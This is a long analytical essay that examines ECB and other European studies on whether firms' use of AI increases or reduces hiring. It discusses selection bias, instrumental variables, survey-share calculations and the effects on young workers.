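The limitation also affects two of the economists' statements. They wrote that AI-intensive firms "tend, on average, to hire rather than fire", and that firms using AI to cut labour costs see negative effects on hiring and positive effects on layoffs. Each statement reports one finding rather than separate findings about growth and cuts, because an ordered probit that estimates a group is more likely to grow must also estimate that it is less likely to shrink.

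Firm size shows why the assumption can fail. A company with 5,000 employees rarely ends a quarter with exactly as many as it started with, whereas a company with four often does. So large firms are likely to report both more rises and more falls than small ones. The economists control for the number of employees, but in the model they describe, this control shifts the hidden tendency up or down and does not bring the two cut-offs closer together. That could distort the comparison for any AI use, which is much more common in large firms. It should matter less for significant use, which is about equally common in firms of every size.

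Economists can check for this problem by running two simpler regressions, one for whether headcount rose and one for whether it fell. This allows for the possibility that significant users of AI were more likely to do both, or less likely to do both. Lebastard and Sondermann do not report such a check, though SAFE already has the survey answers needed for it. The check would show whether significant users were less likely to cut staff or only more likely to add them.

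## Whether AI use causes the extra hiring

Lebastard and Sondermann compared firms that had chosen to use AI heavily with firms that had not. To conclude from this that AI causes hiring, a reader has to accept the following argument:

1. In late 2025, firms making significant use of AI were more likely to add staff than other firms.
2. Once the economists allow for size, age, sector, country and current business, the two groups differ in nothing else that affects hiring.
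3. So AI explains the extra hiring.

The survey supports reasonably well the finding that firms that use AI heavily hire more. The claim that they don't otherwise differ from other firms is weaker. At least part of the 4% difference probably reflects the kind of firm that adopts AI heavily, and nobody has yet shown that AI caused the rest.

### Ambition, money and timing

Two furniture makers in the same country might each have 40 employees and flat sales. One owner decides to start exporting, so she uses AI to write quotes and product descriptions in four languages and hires three salespeople. The other owner plans to retire in a few years and does neither. Both could give the same answers about size, turnover, profit and investment, so in a regression the three jobs would look like an effect of AI when they came from the decision to export. Economists call this selection, meaning that the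 firms differed before one of them adopted AI, in a way that also affects hiring.

A fairly modest hidden difference between firms could produce the whole 4 points. Suppose that 35% of firms that are ambitious in this sense grow in a given quarter, compared with 15% of the rest. If 25% of ordinary firms are ambitious, 20% of ordinary firms grow. If 45% of significant users are ambitious, 24% of significant users grow, even if AI has no effect on hiring.

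That example requires a 20-point gap in ambition, and Ferrando and colleagues found a gap almost as large, 17 points, in expectations of higher turnover. AI may have caused some of this optimism, and Lebastard and Sondermann's controls for outlook and expected investment capture some of it, so the gap their regression leaves unaccounted for is probably smaller. Still, firms with similar recent results can evidently have very different plans.

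Data on firms from before an AI tool went on sale give better evidence of selection. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 large companies in the Americas and Europe and recorded when each one bought GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests and explains computer code. Early adopters were already hiring more workers each month before the business version was launched in January 2023, so Copilot cannot have caused that hiring. These companies are far larger than most firms in SAFE, and 62% have their headquarters in the United States, but European adopters are also unlikely to be a random selection of firms.

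Selection can also hide a benefit. If a struggling firm turns to AI to save money and then cuts jobs it would have cut anyway, a simple comparison will attribute those losses to AI.

Growth may also lead firms to adopt AI. A firm that has had two good years has cash for both new software and new staff. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms that used internal funds were 8.7 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms of similar size, sector and country that did not. The difference was 7.2 points for subsidised bank loans and 5.4 points for ordinary ones. These figures cover any degree of AI use and don't prove that the money came before adoption, but they are at least as consistent with success leading to AI use as with the reverse.

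The SAFE data do not show whether firms started using AI before or after they hired. Interviewers asked about AI use and the change in headcount in the same interview, but did not ask when the firm had started using AI. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their results on employment rest on "a snapshot".

### The cost of controlling for turnover

Controlling for turnover removes some of this selection, but it also removes some of the scale effect, which is the hiring that follows when AI raises a firm's sales. A builder that wins a large contract will hire whether or not it uses AI, so it should be compared with other firms whose sales rose. But a firm whose sales rose because of AI also tells the interviewer that its turnover increased, so the economists cannot control for one kind of growth without controlling for the other.

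The control can also distort comparisons between firms whose sales stayed flat. Suppose a travel agency lost its largest corporate client, but AI brought in enough new customers that quarter to keep its sales flat. The regression compares it with agencies whose sales stayed flat without AI. Its underlying business is weaker than theirs, because its sales would have fallen without AI. If the agency hires less for that reason, the regression's estimate of AI's effect on hiring will be too low.

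Controlling for changes in investment may also remove part of the effect the economists want to measure, because money spent on an AI system can count as investment.

The 4% therefore does not capture the full difference in hiring associated with heavy AI use, and it does not isolate AI's effect. This fits poorly with Lebastard and Sondermann's suggestion that AI helps firms scale up, because their estimate already excludes much of the hiring that follows from higher sales. It can still include hiring in anticipation of future sales, or hiring beyond what higher sales normally require.

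Rerunning the regression without turnover, profit and investment would show how much these controls matter, but the new estimate would include more selection as well as more of the scale effect. It would be better to control for how fast each firm was growing before it adopted AI. Some firms answer SAFE in consecutive rounds, which provides part of this history, but the economists would also need to know when each firm adopted AI.

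### Looking for adoption that has nothing to do with ambition

Economists often deal with selection by finding an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation in AI adoption that affects hiring only through adoption. Raymond and Dillon used the dates of companies' contract reviews with GitHub. Every company in their sample already used GitHub to manage its code and had these reviews on a fixed schedule. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and budget holders all have to approve new software. A scheduled review brings them together anyway, so companies with an early review tended to adopt Copilot sooner. The companies had agreed these dates before Copilot's business version existed, so the dates should be unrelated to whether a company was about to expand.

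A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. This fall is an average over all reviewed companies, although only about a fifth of them had adopted because of the review. Raymond and Dillon therefore divided the fall in hiring by the rise in adoption. For the companies that the review had prompted to adopt, they estimate that technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. (They make the calculation with quarterly data and logarithms, so dividing 7.6% by a fifth gives a somewhat different answer.)

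Simple comparisons of the same companies could be used to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. Around the date of adoption, adopters' technical hiring was 5.1% lower and their technical headcount was 1.8% higher. They had hired heavily in 2021 and slowed down in 2022, so when they bought Copilot, their hiring was falling from a peak but their workforce was still large.

The 29% fall doesn't contradict the ECB post. It concerns technical workers at companies with about 8,000 employees on average, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in departures or in total technical headcount over the first year. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) But their results are a reason to interpret SAFE cautiously, because companies that adopt AI can be growing for other reasons.

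### American firms as stand-ins

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) tried to test for a causal effect in Europe in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. The six economists work at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank (EIB), and their paper, like the ECB post, gives its authors' own views. They used the EIB's annual investment survey for 2019 to 2024, which covers more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States, and linked it to company accounts. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of its business.

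Adopters in this survey differed from other firms. About 71% had a formal system for tracking performance against targets, compared with 46% of non-adopters, and 49% had recently introduced a new product, service or process, compared with 37%. Adopters also had more trouble finding skilled staff, which is consistent with some firms turning to AI because they cannot recruit fast enough.

To get around these differences, Aldasoro and colleagues replaced each EU firm's own adoption with that of similar American firms. They first sorted firms by sector and size class. Within each group, they found the five US firms most like each EU firm in four respects:

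- investment per employee
- recent innovation
- use of a formal performance-monitoring system
- whether the firm had issued bonds or shares

The EU firm received a 1 if at least three of the five American companies used AI, and a 0 otherwise. The regression used this number in place of the firm's own answer. The reasoning is that a Danish manager's ambition cannot influence whether American companies use AI. Their adoption should reflect how useful AI is to that type of firm.

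The next table gives the estimated difference in the number of employees. All four estimates control for the firm's size class and age, and for anything common to firms in the same country, sector and year. The financial controls are total assets, investment, profitability and debt, all from the year before.

| Measure of AI adoption | Without financial controls | With financial controls |
|---|---|---|
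| The EU firm's own adoption | +12.5% | +7.9% |
| Adoption by its US matches | +5.3% | −1.2% |

EU firms that used AI had about 8% more employees than similar firms that didn't. When Aldasoro and colleagues used the adoption of matched American firms instead of the EU firms' own, the estimate was −1.2% (standard error 1.0, 95% range −3.2% to +0.8%), so they detected no effect on employment in either direction.

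That range is probably a little too narrow. The survey has only about 800 American firms a year, so each is matched to about 75 European ones on average, and the result depends on which American firms happened to take part. For their main productivity estimate, the economists allowed for this by repeatedly redrawing the American sample, which gave a standard error of 1.9 instead of the 1.5 from their simpler method. For employment, they report only the standard error from the simpler method. If the correction were proportionally as large, the range would be about −3.7% to +1.3%.

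In its *Economic Bulletin*, the ECB (2026) described these findings as in line with the blog post. Both indicate that AI was not replacing workers on average, but they differ on extra hiring, which the American matches don't show once the financial controls are included.

### Two figures of 4%

The main finding of Aldasoro and colleagues is that AI raises labour productivity, measured as turnover per employee, by 4%. This is unrelated to the 4% in Lebastard and Sondermann's ECB post, which is a difference in the chance that a firm's headcount rises. A firm could become more productive without becoming more likely to add staff, or the reverse.

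The productivity estimate is also less certain than its prominence suggests. It is 4.1% with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 7.8%. The estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the 1% level that the stars in the paper's table indicate.

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that AI makes workers more productive without reducing their number. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant productivity difference between AI users and non-users in SAFE as a whole, though they did find one in information technology, communications and research. However, they classify firms by whether turnover did better than headcount, and they leave out firms where both rose. Those are the firms in which AI might have led to more sales and then to more jobs, so their indicator is a poor test of the scale effect.

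### How far to trust the American matches

The −1.2% comes from comparing EU firms whose American matches mostly use AI with EU firms whose matches mostly don't. Many firms in the first group will not use AI themselves, and some in the second group will. To find the effect of a firm's own adoption, one would have to divide the −1.2% by the difference in adoption between the two groups. Raymond and Dillon make this division, but Aldasoro and colleagues do not, and their paper does not report the difference. The following table shows the effect implied by several possible differences, treating each as known exactly.

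| Difference in EU firms' own adoption | Implied effect of adoption on employment | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | −1% | −3% to +1% |
| 50 points | −2% | −6% to +2% |
| 20 points | −6% | −15% to +4% |
| 10 points | −11% | −27% to +8% |

Other things equal, an EU firm with a performance-monitoring system was 11 percentage points more likely to use AI, and a firm that had recently innovated was 6 points more likely. A firm with both was therefore only about 17 points more likely to use AI than a firm with neither. The American matches also reflect these traits imperfectly, so the true difference is probably near the bottom of the table. In that case, "no detectable effect" is consistent with anything from a substantial loss of jobs to a moderate gain.

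A deeper problem is that the matching does not remove all the selection it should. The Danish manager cannot influence American firms, but her firm's characteristics determine which ones the economists choose. If her firm is innovative and tracks its performance closely, its matches will be similar, and such firms use AI more often. Innovation and good management can increase employment directly, and the regression does not control for them. The matches may also share traits that nobody measured, such as ambitious leadership.

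Matching on investment per employee could push the estimate the other way. If two firms invest the same amount, the one with fewer employees has higher investment per employee, and American firms with high investment per employee are more likely to use AI. EU firms with fewer workers would therefore tend to receive a 1 for that reason alone, which would make AI appear to lower employment and raise turnover per employee. The effect may be small, since the economists compare firms within size classes and adoption rises only slightly with investment per employee, but it would push both main results in the direction the economists found.

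The financial controls matter as much to the American estimate as turnover does in the ECB regression. If the American matches were as good as random, adding controls should hardly change the estimate, but it falls from +5.3% to −1.2%, perhaps partly because a third of the observations drop out for lack of data. The controls may have removed selection bias, but they may also have removed growth that AI caused. The regression holds size class and total assets fixed, so it tends to miss jobs at a firm that AI helped to grow from 40 employees to 60 or to acquire a second warehouse.

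Aldasoro and colleagues can answer some other objections. They compare firms within the same country, sector and year, which removes anything common to the whole industry, such as a boom that raises both American adoption and European employment. Their main results hold with three or seven matches as well as with five. Matching reduced the gap in investment per employee between EU and US firms from 8.2% to 0.8%. Strict rules on dismissal might have hidden displacement in some countries, so they also checked whether the employment result varied with job protection, and it did not.

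The economists have a weaker answer to questions about what they measured and when. In the EIB survey, a supermarket that analyses loyalty-card data counts as an adopter even if it uses nothing most people would call AI. The survey also groups together everything from use in one department to a business organised around the technology. SAFE's definition is broad too, but it separates significant use from experiments. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so at most two of the six survey years fully reflect the spread of generative AI. The study is mainly evidence about older data analysis and machine learning, and it can't rule out that newer tools affect employment differently.

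Despite these weaknesses, the study should lower confidence that AI caused the hiring difference in the ECB post. In a large European sample, firms that used AI had more employees, but most or all of that association disappeared when the economists tried to remove the influence of each firm's own choice to use AI. The same could easily be true in SAFE.

### What significant users expect to do next

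According to the ECB paper that Ferrando and colleagues published in July 2026, significant users of AI expect 1.1 percentage points of extra headcount growth over 12 months, which would mean about two extra people at a firm with 200 employees.

The economists describe the estimate as "imprecisely measured". It is also based on firms' plans, which they may not carry out. The paper's abstract overstates the result by reporting that AI adoption "is positively associated with employment growth" without mentioning the imprecision.

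Ferrando and colleagues use different controls from the ECB post. They control for each firm's size, sector and country and its turnover and fixed investment over the past three months, but not for the sales it expects in the coming year. Their estimate can therefore include future hiring that follows from AI-driven growth, which helps if the aim is to capture the scale effect. But it also includes hiring by firms that expect to grow for other reasons. Significant users are much more likely to expect higher turnover, so the 1.1-point estimate would be hard to interpret causally even if it were precise.

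### The experiment on competitors' investment

The December round of SAFE included an experiment with random assignment, which is the best protection against selection. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues analysed the 3,316 firms that answered all the key questions. Firms that learned what share of similar companies had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy, planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.3% among the rest.

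The information went to a randomly chosen group, so ambition cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Beforehand, 70.0% of one group and 69.4% of the other were using AI. The effect seems to have come from news about domestic competitors. Each percentage point this news added to an executive's forecast of the share of domestic competitors that would invest in AI raised the firm's own planned share by 0.57 points. Changes in beliefs about firms in Germany, France and Italy had no detectable effect.

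The experiment is good evidence about why firms invest in AI, but so far it provides none about employment. Baumann and colleagues measured beliefs and investment plans, and used the number of employees only as a background characteristic. The headcount changes that firms reported in December had already happened, so information given during the interview could not have affected them.

Economists could return to the same firms later and compare how many people each group had hired, but the difference would probably be too small to detect. If the information led 5 in every 100 firms to become significant users, and significant use raised the chance of growing by 4 percentage points, the share of growing firms would differ between the groups by 0.2 points. The margin of error with 3,316 firms would be about 2.7 points. A difference in hiring might also reflect more than the use of AI, because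 the information could affect hiring directly. For instance, an executive who feared falling behind might recruit a data specialist without using any more AI.

*Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann, 2025), the experiment's public registration, lists beliefs about competitors and the firm's own intention to invest as the only primary outcomes. It also mentions a possible follow-up survey and a link to company accounts, but leaves open whether either would be feasible. Company accounts would at least give the number of people each firm employed.

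## Which firms and workers gain or lose behind the average

Lebastard and Sondermann also grouped firms that use AI by their reasons for using it. Firms that use it for research, development and innovation drive the extra hiring. Firms that use it to cut labour costs hire less and lay off more than similar firms. In the text, they report the direction of each result but not its size.

### How a positive average can contain job cuts

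Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, and 20% of comparable firms without it add staff in a given quarter. In the table below, the sizes of the first two groups are based on shares the ECB published, but the chances of adding staff are invented.

| Reason for using AI | Firms | Chance of growing | Firms that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | 130 | 30% | 39 |
| Cutting labour costs | 150 | 14% | 21 |
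| Anything else | 720 | 20% | 144 |
| All AI users | 1,000 | 20.4% | 204 |

On average, the AI users are 0.4 points more likely to grow than firms without AI, even though the 150 cost-cutters are 6 points less likely to. The 0.4-point average difference is too small to detect in SAFE, which fits with Lebastard and Sondermann reporting no significant difference for AI users as a whole.

The economists wrote that the cost-cutting firms are too few to offset "the overall positive effects observed to date". This is hard to defend for AI users as a whole, because they found no significant positive effect among them. The claim works only for significant users and for firms that invest in AI.

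The results by motive are also more vulnerable to selection bias than the 4% figure, because a firm's reason for using AI often reflects plans it already had. A retailer that is closing shops anyway is likely to name labour costs as its reason, and a firm that starts a research project will probably hire engineers and buy AI tools at the same time. Interviewers also asked about motives and headcount in the same call, and an executive who has just cut staff may be more likely to say the firm uses AI to save on staff. The results are therefore decent evidence of which AI users were growing or shrinking, but only weak evidence that the purpose of the AI caused the difference.

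It is also unclear whether firms that use AI more do so for different reasons. The ECB's report on the December round found that firms cite similar reasons however much they use AI. But ECB researchers wrote in a later post, covered in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Intense AI Use Still Rare Among Euro Zone Firms, ECB Researchers Find*, that early-stage users often cite cost reductions and efficiency, while intensive users "are more frequently motivated by growth and innovation". If the later post is right, the extra hiring at significant users and at innovators is partly the same hiring.

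### Is it really only 15%?

According to Lebastard and Sondermann, "only 15% of firms that use AI" cite lower labour costs as a factor. The true share is probably higher, because interviewers asked each AI user for its two main reasons and the published figures leave no room for a second one:

| Reason for using AI | Published share |
|---|---|
| Improve core processes | 33% |
| Improve administrative and other supporting processes | 29% |
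| Reduce personnel costs | 15% |
| Support research, development and innovation | 13% |
| Expand the range of products or services | 10% |

These shares add up to 100%. If every firm had named two reasons and the ECB had counted firms, they would add up to 200%. Interviewers also asked for two reasons why firms don't use AI, or don't use it more, and the six shares in the ECB's report add up to 101%.

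The ECB most likely divided the number of times firms named each reason by the total number of answers. Its report describes the two kinds of process improvement as "accounting for 33% and 29% of usage", which fits that reading. But the chart is labelled "percentages of respondents", and Ferrando and colleagues, who report almost identical figures, also describe them as shares of firms. Neither document explains the calculation.

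If the figures are shares of answers, converting them takes one step:

share of firms naming a reason = share of answers × average number of reasons per firm

With two reasons per firm, 15% of answers means that 30% of AI users want to cut labour costs. With an average of 1.5 reasons, it means 22.5%. The figure of 15% is right only if hardly any firm gave a second reason. (The ECB may instead have counted only the first reason each firm gave. That would also produce a total of 100%, but it would leave out every firm that named labour costs second, so 15% would still be too low.)

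This problem probably doesn't affect the regressions, since Lebastard and Sondermann classified each firm by whether it had declared the reason. The correction also doesn't shift the average towards job losses, because the share of firms using AI for research and innovation would rise too, from 13% to as much as 26%. Both groups would be larger than the post implies, and they could overlap, since a firm can name both reasons.

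Nearly a third of AI-using firms may already see the technology as a way to spend less on staff, which makes the word "only" less reassuring. The ECB offers researchers an anonymised dataset of individual answers, so anyone with access could find the actual share by counting the firms.

### Shops, software companies and start-ups

Ferrando and colleagues break the reasons down by sector. If the figures are shares of answers rather than of firms, the share of firms giving each reason could be up to twice as high. The sectors can still be compared as long as firms in each named about the same number of reasons.

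| Sector | Reduce personnel costs | Support research and innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 21% | 9% |
| Construction | 18% | 14% |
| Accommodation and transport | 18% | 9% |
| Information technology, communications and research | 9% | 23% |

As a motive for using AI, wholesalers and retailers name labour costs more than twice as often as research and innovation. In information technology and research, the order is reversed. If the results by motive are a guide, a shop assistant and a software developer face quite different prospects even when both their employers use AI.

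Significant users of AI hire more even when compared with non-users of the same size and sector. Ferrando and colleagues found that significant users were 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to report a larger workforce after adjusting for size, sector and location, not far below the raw gap of 25 points in the net balance. The difference shrinks to about 4 points only when Lebastard and Sondermann also adjust for turnover, profits and other business conditions.

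Labour costs can also be a reason for growing firms to use AI. Among AI users backed by venture capital, personnel costs account for 21% of the reasons given for using it, as high a share as in trade. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these firms see AI as a way to scale up efficiently. For example, a start-up that expects to double its sales might use AI to do so with ten new employees instead of twenty. Its headcount would still rise, but by less than it would have without AI.

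Young firms show a similar pattern. For firms up to five years old, the shares Ferrando and colleagues give for the four other reasons add up to 81%, which leaves about 19% for labour costs. The figure is rough because the sample includes so few young firms, but it suggests that young firms, which are the most likely to use AI heavily, are at least as interested in saving on staff as older ones.

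### Small firms hire, large firms don't

Lebastard and Sondermann report that small firms drive the hiring effect, while AI is neutral for employment at large firms. They say this right after discussing investment in AI, and it isn't entirely clear whether the finding also applies to significant use of AI. They don't define "small".

One explanation is that small and large firms use AI for different reasons. In the data of Ferrando and colleagues, firms with fewer than ten employees more often use it to support research and innovation (16%, against 12% at large firms) and to expand their range of products (14% against 9%). Medium-sized and large firms attach more importance to cutting personnel costs. These differences are modest, and *Adopting and investing in AI*, an earlier paper by the same four economists (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026), reported "no significant differences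 across size classes" in the reasons firms give.

Among firms that use AI heavily, it may also matter more to the small ones than to the large ones. Small and medium-sized firms that were significant users planned to put 21% of their investment into AI over the following year, compared with 17% at large firms, though some of the smaller firms presumably sell AI.

Another explanation is that a new job is more likely to show up in SAFE when the firm is small. If a design studio with eight employees hires someone to run its AI tools, it reports an increase in headcount. A company with 5,000 employees gains and loses dozens of people every quarter, so hiring twenty AI specialists may not change its answer. Even if AI led both firms to hire at the same rate, only the small firm's answer would show it.

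The survey is also weak evidence that the effect on large firms is "neutral". Only 383 large firms took part in December, and 7–8% of large firms report significant use of AI, which comes to about 30 companies. For a group that small, the margin of error on the chance of growing is roughly 15 percentage points either way. The investment data are better, because 47% of large firms had invested in AI, but the margin would still be about 7 or 8 points if the June round had a similar proportion of large firms. A true effect of 4 points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

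Lebastard and Sondermann support their result by firm size with "a similar study by the European Investment Bank", which they do not name. They probably mean the paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, which uses the bank's survey and has co-authors who work there. That paper's main employment estimate covers firms of all sizes and shows no detectable effect. This is consistent with a neutral effect at large firms but does not support the finding of extra hiring at small ones.

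The size difference that Ferrando and colleagues highlight from the same paper is in productivity, where the gains go mainly to medium-sized and large firms. Both patterns can be true. A large insurer's call-centre supplier might handle more calls with the same staff, while a small software firm hires two developers despite little productivity gain. But the studies would then describe different benefits going to different firms, and so would agree less closely than the footnote suggests.

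### The workers SAFE can't tell apart

SAFE records only the direction of net hiring, so a firm can report growth while it recruits experienced staff and stops replacing the juniors who leave. Lebastard and Sondermann think many of the new hires are likely to be highly skilled, because firms want to use AI for research. That is plausible for the innovators, but there is little evidence for it in the survey. Significant users of AI did report rising labour costs more often than non-users (a net 59% against 49%), but this could be due to either expensive specialists or a larger workforce.

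Expected pay doesn't help much either. Ferrando and colleagues first reported that significant users expected wages to rise 0.6 percentage points more over the next year than non-users did, but their later, longer paper found no significant difference. In any case, the survey question was about the pay of current employees, so it could not show what newcomers earned.

Surveys of workers give a better idea of who could benefit. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that 12% used generative AI in their jobs. The share ranged from under 3% in some countries to about a quarter in others. Use was highest in occupations whose tasks suit the technology, particularly among people who had a degree, did analytical work or had a say in how their workplace was run. Women used it less than men, and the gap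 was concentrated in the occupations where AI is most useful.

Henseke also tested whether AI was changing what people do at work. People whose jobs are already changing may be quicker to pick up AI, so to reduce this selection effect, Henseke used differences between countries in how far AI had spread within similar occupations. This comparison showed no clear effect on the tasks workers lost or gained. However, most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and there were so few AI users that only a large effect would have been visible.

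Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, which is outside the euro area. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose results Henseke summarises, studied 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. About 8% of chatbot users had entirely new tasks because of AI, and the share was 17% where the employer actively promoted it. Workers mostly spent the time they saved on other work. AI use had not yet affected earnings or hours. These findings are reassuring for people who already have jobs in exposed occupations, but average earnings and hours are little help in judging the effect on applicants whom employers never hired.

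### Young people in exposed occupations

The clearest evidence of losses is about people starting their careers, and the best-known study is American. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations remained stable.

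"Relative" means compared with less exposed jobs. If employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, a relative decline of 16% would mean that their employment in more exposed jobs fell by about 8%.

The economists controlled for shocks to individual firms, so struggling employers that cut jobs of every kind cannot explain the result. It also held when they excluded technology companies, whose hiring might have slumped for other reasons. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting the worker. This resembles the split by motive in SAFE, although SAFE classifies firms rather than occupations.

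Brynjolfsson and colleagues are appropriately cautious in describing their results as "consistent with" an effect of AI on entry-level workers. Lebastard and Sondermann are also right that American results don't transfer directly to Europe, where investment and adoption have developed differently.

German evidence from late 2026 suggests an effect in the same direction, but it looks smaller. A press release from IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, reports no general slump in employment in occupations strongly influenced by AI (*KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen*). It does report a small but increasingly negative association among young workers. Ketheeswaran's (2026) article in the institute's magazine, *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, describes the effect on young workers as small compared with business-cycle fluctuations.

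A month later, ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) introduced an indicator that compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. Employment of young people starting their careers is falling in the occupations most exposed to AI, while overall employment is stable. Clemens Fuest, the institute's president, sees "no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI" in its English summary, *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), but says career starters are the first to feel the change.

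The two institutes find the same pattern, but ifo describes the effect on young people as strong in its headline, while IAB describes it as small. Neither result contradicts the ECB post, because employment can fall among career starters while remaining stable overall and even growing at the firms that use AI most.

These comparisons are also limited because they sort occupations by what AI could do in them, not by whether a particular employer uses it. Young people's jobs in marketing or programming may disappear because employers have adopted AI, or because a weak economy has made them postpone training anyone. SAFE records which firms use AI but not whom they employ. Separating the two explanations in Europe would require linking firms' use of AI to the age and occupation of their staff.

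Asking employers for their reasons produces a much lower estimate of AI's role. ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), based on an analysis with the job platform Stepstone, found that 29% of human resources managers in Germany were not hiring any career starters. Only 4% of those managers gave AI and automation as a reason, or about 1% of all managers surveyed.

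That 1% probably understates AI's influence. It leaves out companies that still hire graduates but take fewer of them, such as one that now takes six a year instead of ten. Managers may also not know the underlying cause. If AI lets a team manage without an assistant, the team leader may never ask for one, and the personnel department would record that it had no vacancy. Still, if AI were the main obstacle for young applicants, more than 4% of these managers should have noticed. Christina Langer, an economist at ifo and Stepstone, concluded that AI alone cannot explain the difficulties.

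### Cheaper juniors or fewer graduates

AI can also change whom a firm employs without changing how many people it employs. Close to 20% of German companies that use AI found it easy to replace university graduates with non-graduates who use AI, according to an ifo survey that Burger reported on for Reuters in June 2026. About 15% found it easy to replace experienced employees with less experienced ones who use AI. Retailers and wholesalers were the most ready to make these replacements, and trade is also the sector in which SAFE firms most often cite personnel costs.

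SAFE would miss such swaps, and the ifo survey doesn't count them either. It measured how easy companies that use AI think a swap would be. osna.fm's *AI Adoption Sees Companies Replacing Skilled Workforce With Less Qualified, Tech-Assisted Staff* put AI users at 54.5% of the companies surveyed, so those that find graduates easy to replace are about 11% of the total.

Euro Security's *AI is transforming workforce planning* (2026) gives a much more alarming version of the survey, attributing to ifo the finding that "around one in two companies" in Germany considers AI-related job cuts possible. The article does not give an exact figure or the wording of the question, and its claim doesn't match the results that Reuters reported. That share is also far above the roughly one in four companies that expected cuts in ifo's 2025 survey. The writer may have confused the half of companies that use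 AI with companies that plan to cut jobs. The claim is not reliable evidence of planned job cuts.

The June survey seems to conflict with the evidence on career starters, because employers should want more inexperienced people if AI lets them do the work of experienced ones. The effect probably depends on the task. A junior accountant with an AI tool may be able to prepare a tax return that used to need a colleague with ten years' experience, which makes the junior more valuable. But the tool may also take over sorting receipts, which firms used to train juniors. Employment data from Germany so far suggest that this second effect is somewhat stronger. The survey is compatible with that, since only about 15% of AI-using companies thought experienced staff would be easy to replace with less experienced people using AI.

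Companies' expectations about pay also suggest that AI will weaken the position of juniors. *Ifo*, an August 2026 news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung on another ifo survey, stated that far more companies expect AI to lower wages over the next five years than to raise them, and that younger employees are especially likely to be affected. Pappelbaum (2026), in *KI drückt die Löhne*, described the same expectation among companies that already use AI, particularly for staff with little professional experience.

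The German companies' forecast of lower starting pay differs from what Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed in the United States, where employers adjusted the number of young workers much more than their pay. Lower starting salaries might lead some firms to keep hiring juniors they would otherwise have replaced with software. But they might equally be a symptom of falling demand, and young workers would then face both fewer openings and lower pay.

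## From firms that hire to jobs in the whole economy

Even if AI caused all of the extra hiring at the firms that use it heavily, it could still have reduced the number of jobs in the euro area. Lebastard and Sondermann studied which firms grew, not the total number of jobs. SAFE records one new employee and a hundred the same way, so a few large cuts can outweigh many small expansions without the survey showing it. A firm may also grow by taking customers from a rival that then shrinks, and if the rival closes, the survey misses the lost jobs because interviewers can't reach it.

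### Ten translation agencies

Suppose a country has ten translation agencies with 20 employees each. Six adopt AI, lower their prices and each hire one more person to deal with the new clients. Two others keep their clients and staff. One loses clients to the cheaper agencies and lays off eight people, and one closes.

| Agencies | Employees before | Employees after | Answer in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
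| Six that use AI | 120 | 126 | Increased |
| Two that keep their clients | 40 | 40 | Unchanged |
| One that loses clients | 20 | 12 | Decreased |
| One that closes | 20 | 0 | None |
| All ten | 200 | 178 | |

Most of the agencies expanded, but 22 of the 200 jobs disappeared. An interviewer who called afterwards would reach nine agencies and find that all the AI users had grown and none of the others had. Yet those nine agencies together employ two fewer people than before. Weighting the answers by size would not help, because all the agencies started out the same size.

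The agency that lost clients also makes AI's effect on jobs look better than it is, because it belongs to the group the economists compare with AI users. If an agency that uses AI takes a client from one that doesn't, and a translator's job moves with the client, the total number of jobs stays the same but the gap between users and non-users widens. Lebastard and Sondermann control for turnover, which removes some of this distortion because the winner's sales rose and the loser's fell.

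Some of the effects that the survey misses are good for employment. Companies that pay less for translation because of AI can spend the money on something else, which supports jobs at firms that may not use AI. A firm founded last month can also add jobs, but it is probably not yet on the register from which the survey company draws its sample.

Economists can capture most of these effects by comparing regions instead of firms, because a region's employment includes the firms that shrink or close and the new ones that open. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Bonfiglioli and co-authors that compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, and found that AI adoption reduced total employment, in services as well as manufacturing. SAFE covers about 5,000 firms across 12 countries, which is too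 few for such a comparison.

### Why national statistics would not show it

About 7% of firms make significant use of AI, and they are about 4 percentage points more likely to expand. The effect on the share of all firms that expand is therefore:

7% × 4 points = 0.28 points

If 20% of firms would have expanded in a quarter without AI, the share with AI would be 20.3%. SAFE could not detect that change from one round to the next, because its margin of error on such a share is about 1 percentage point.

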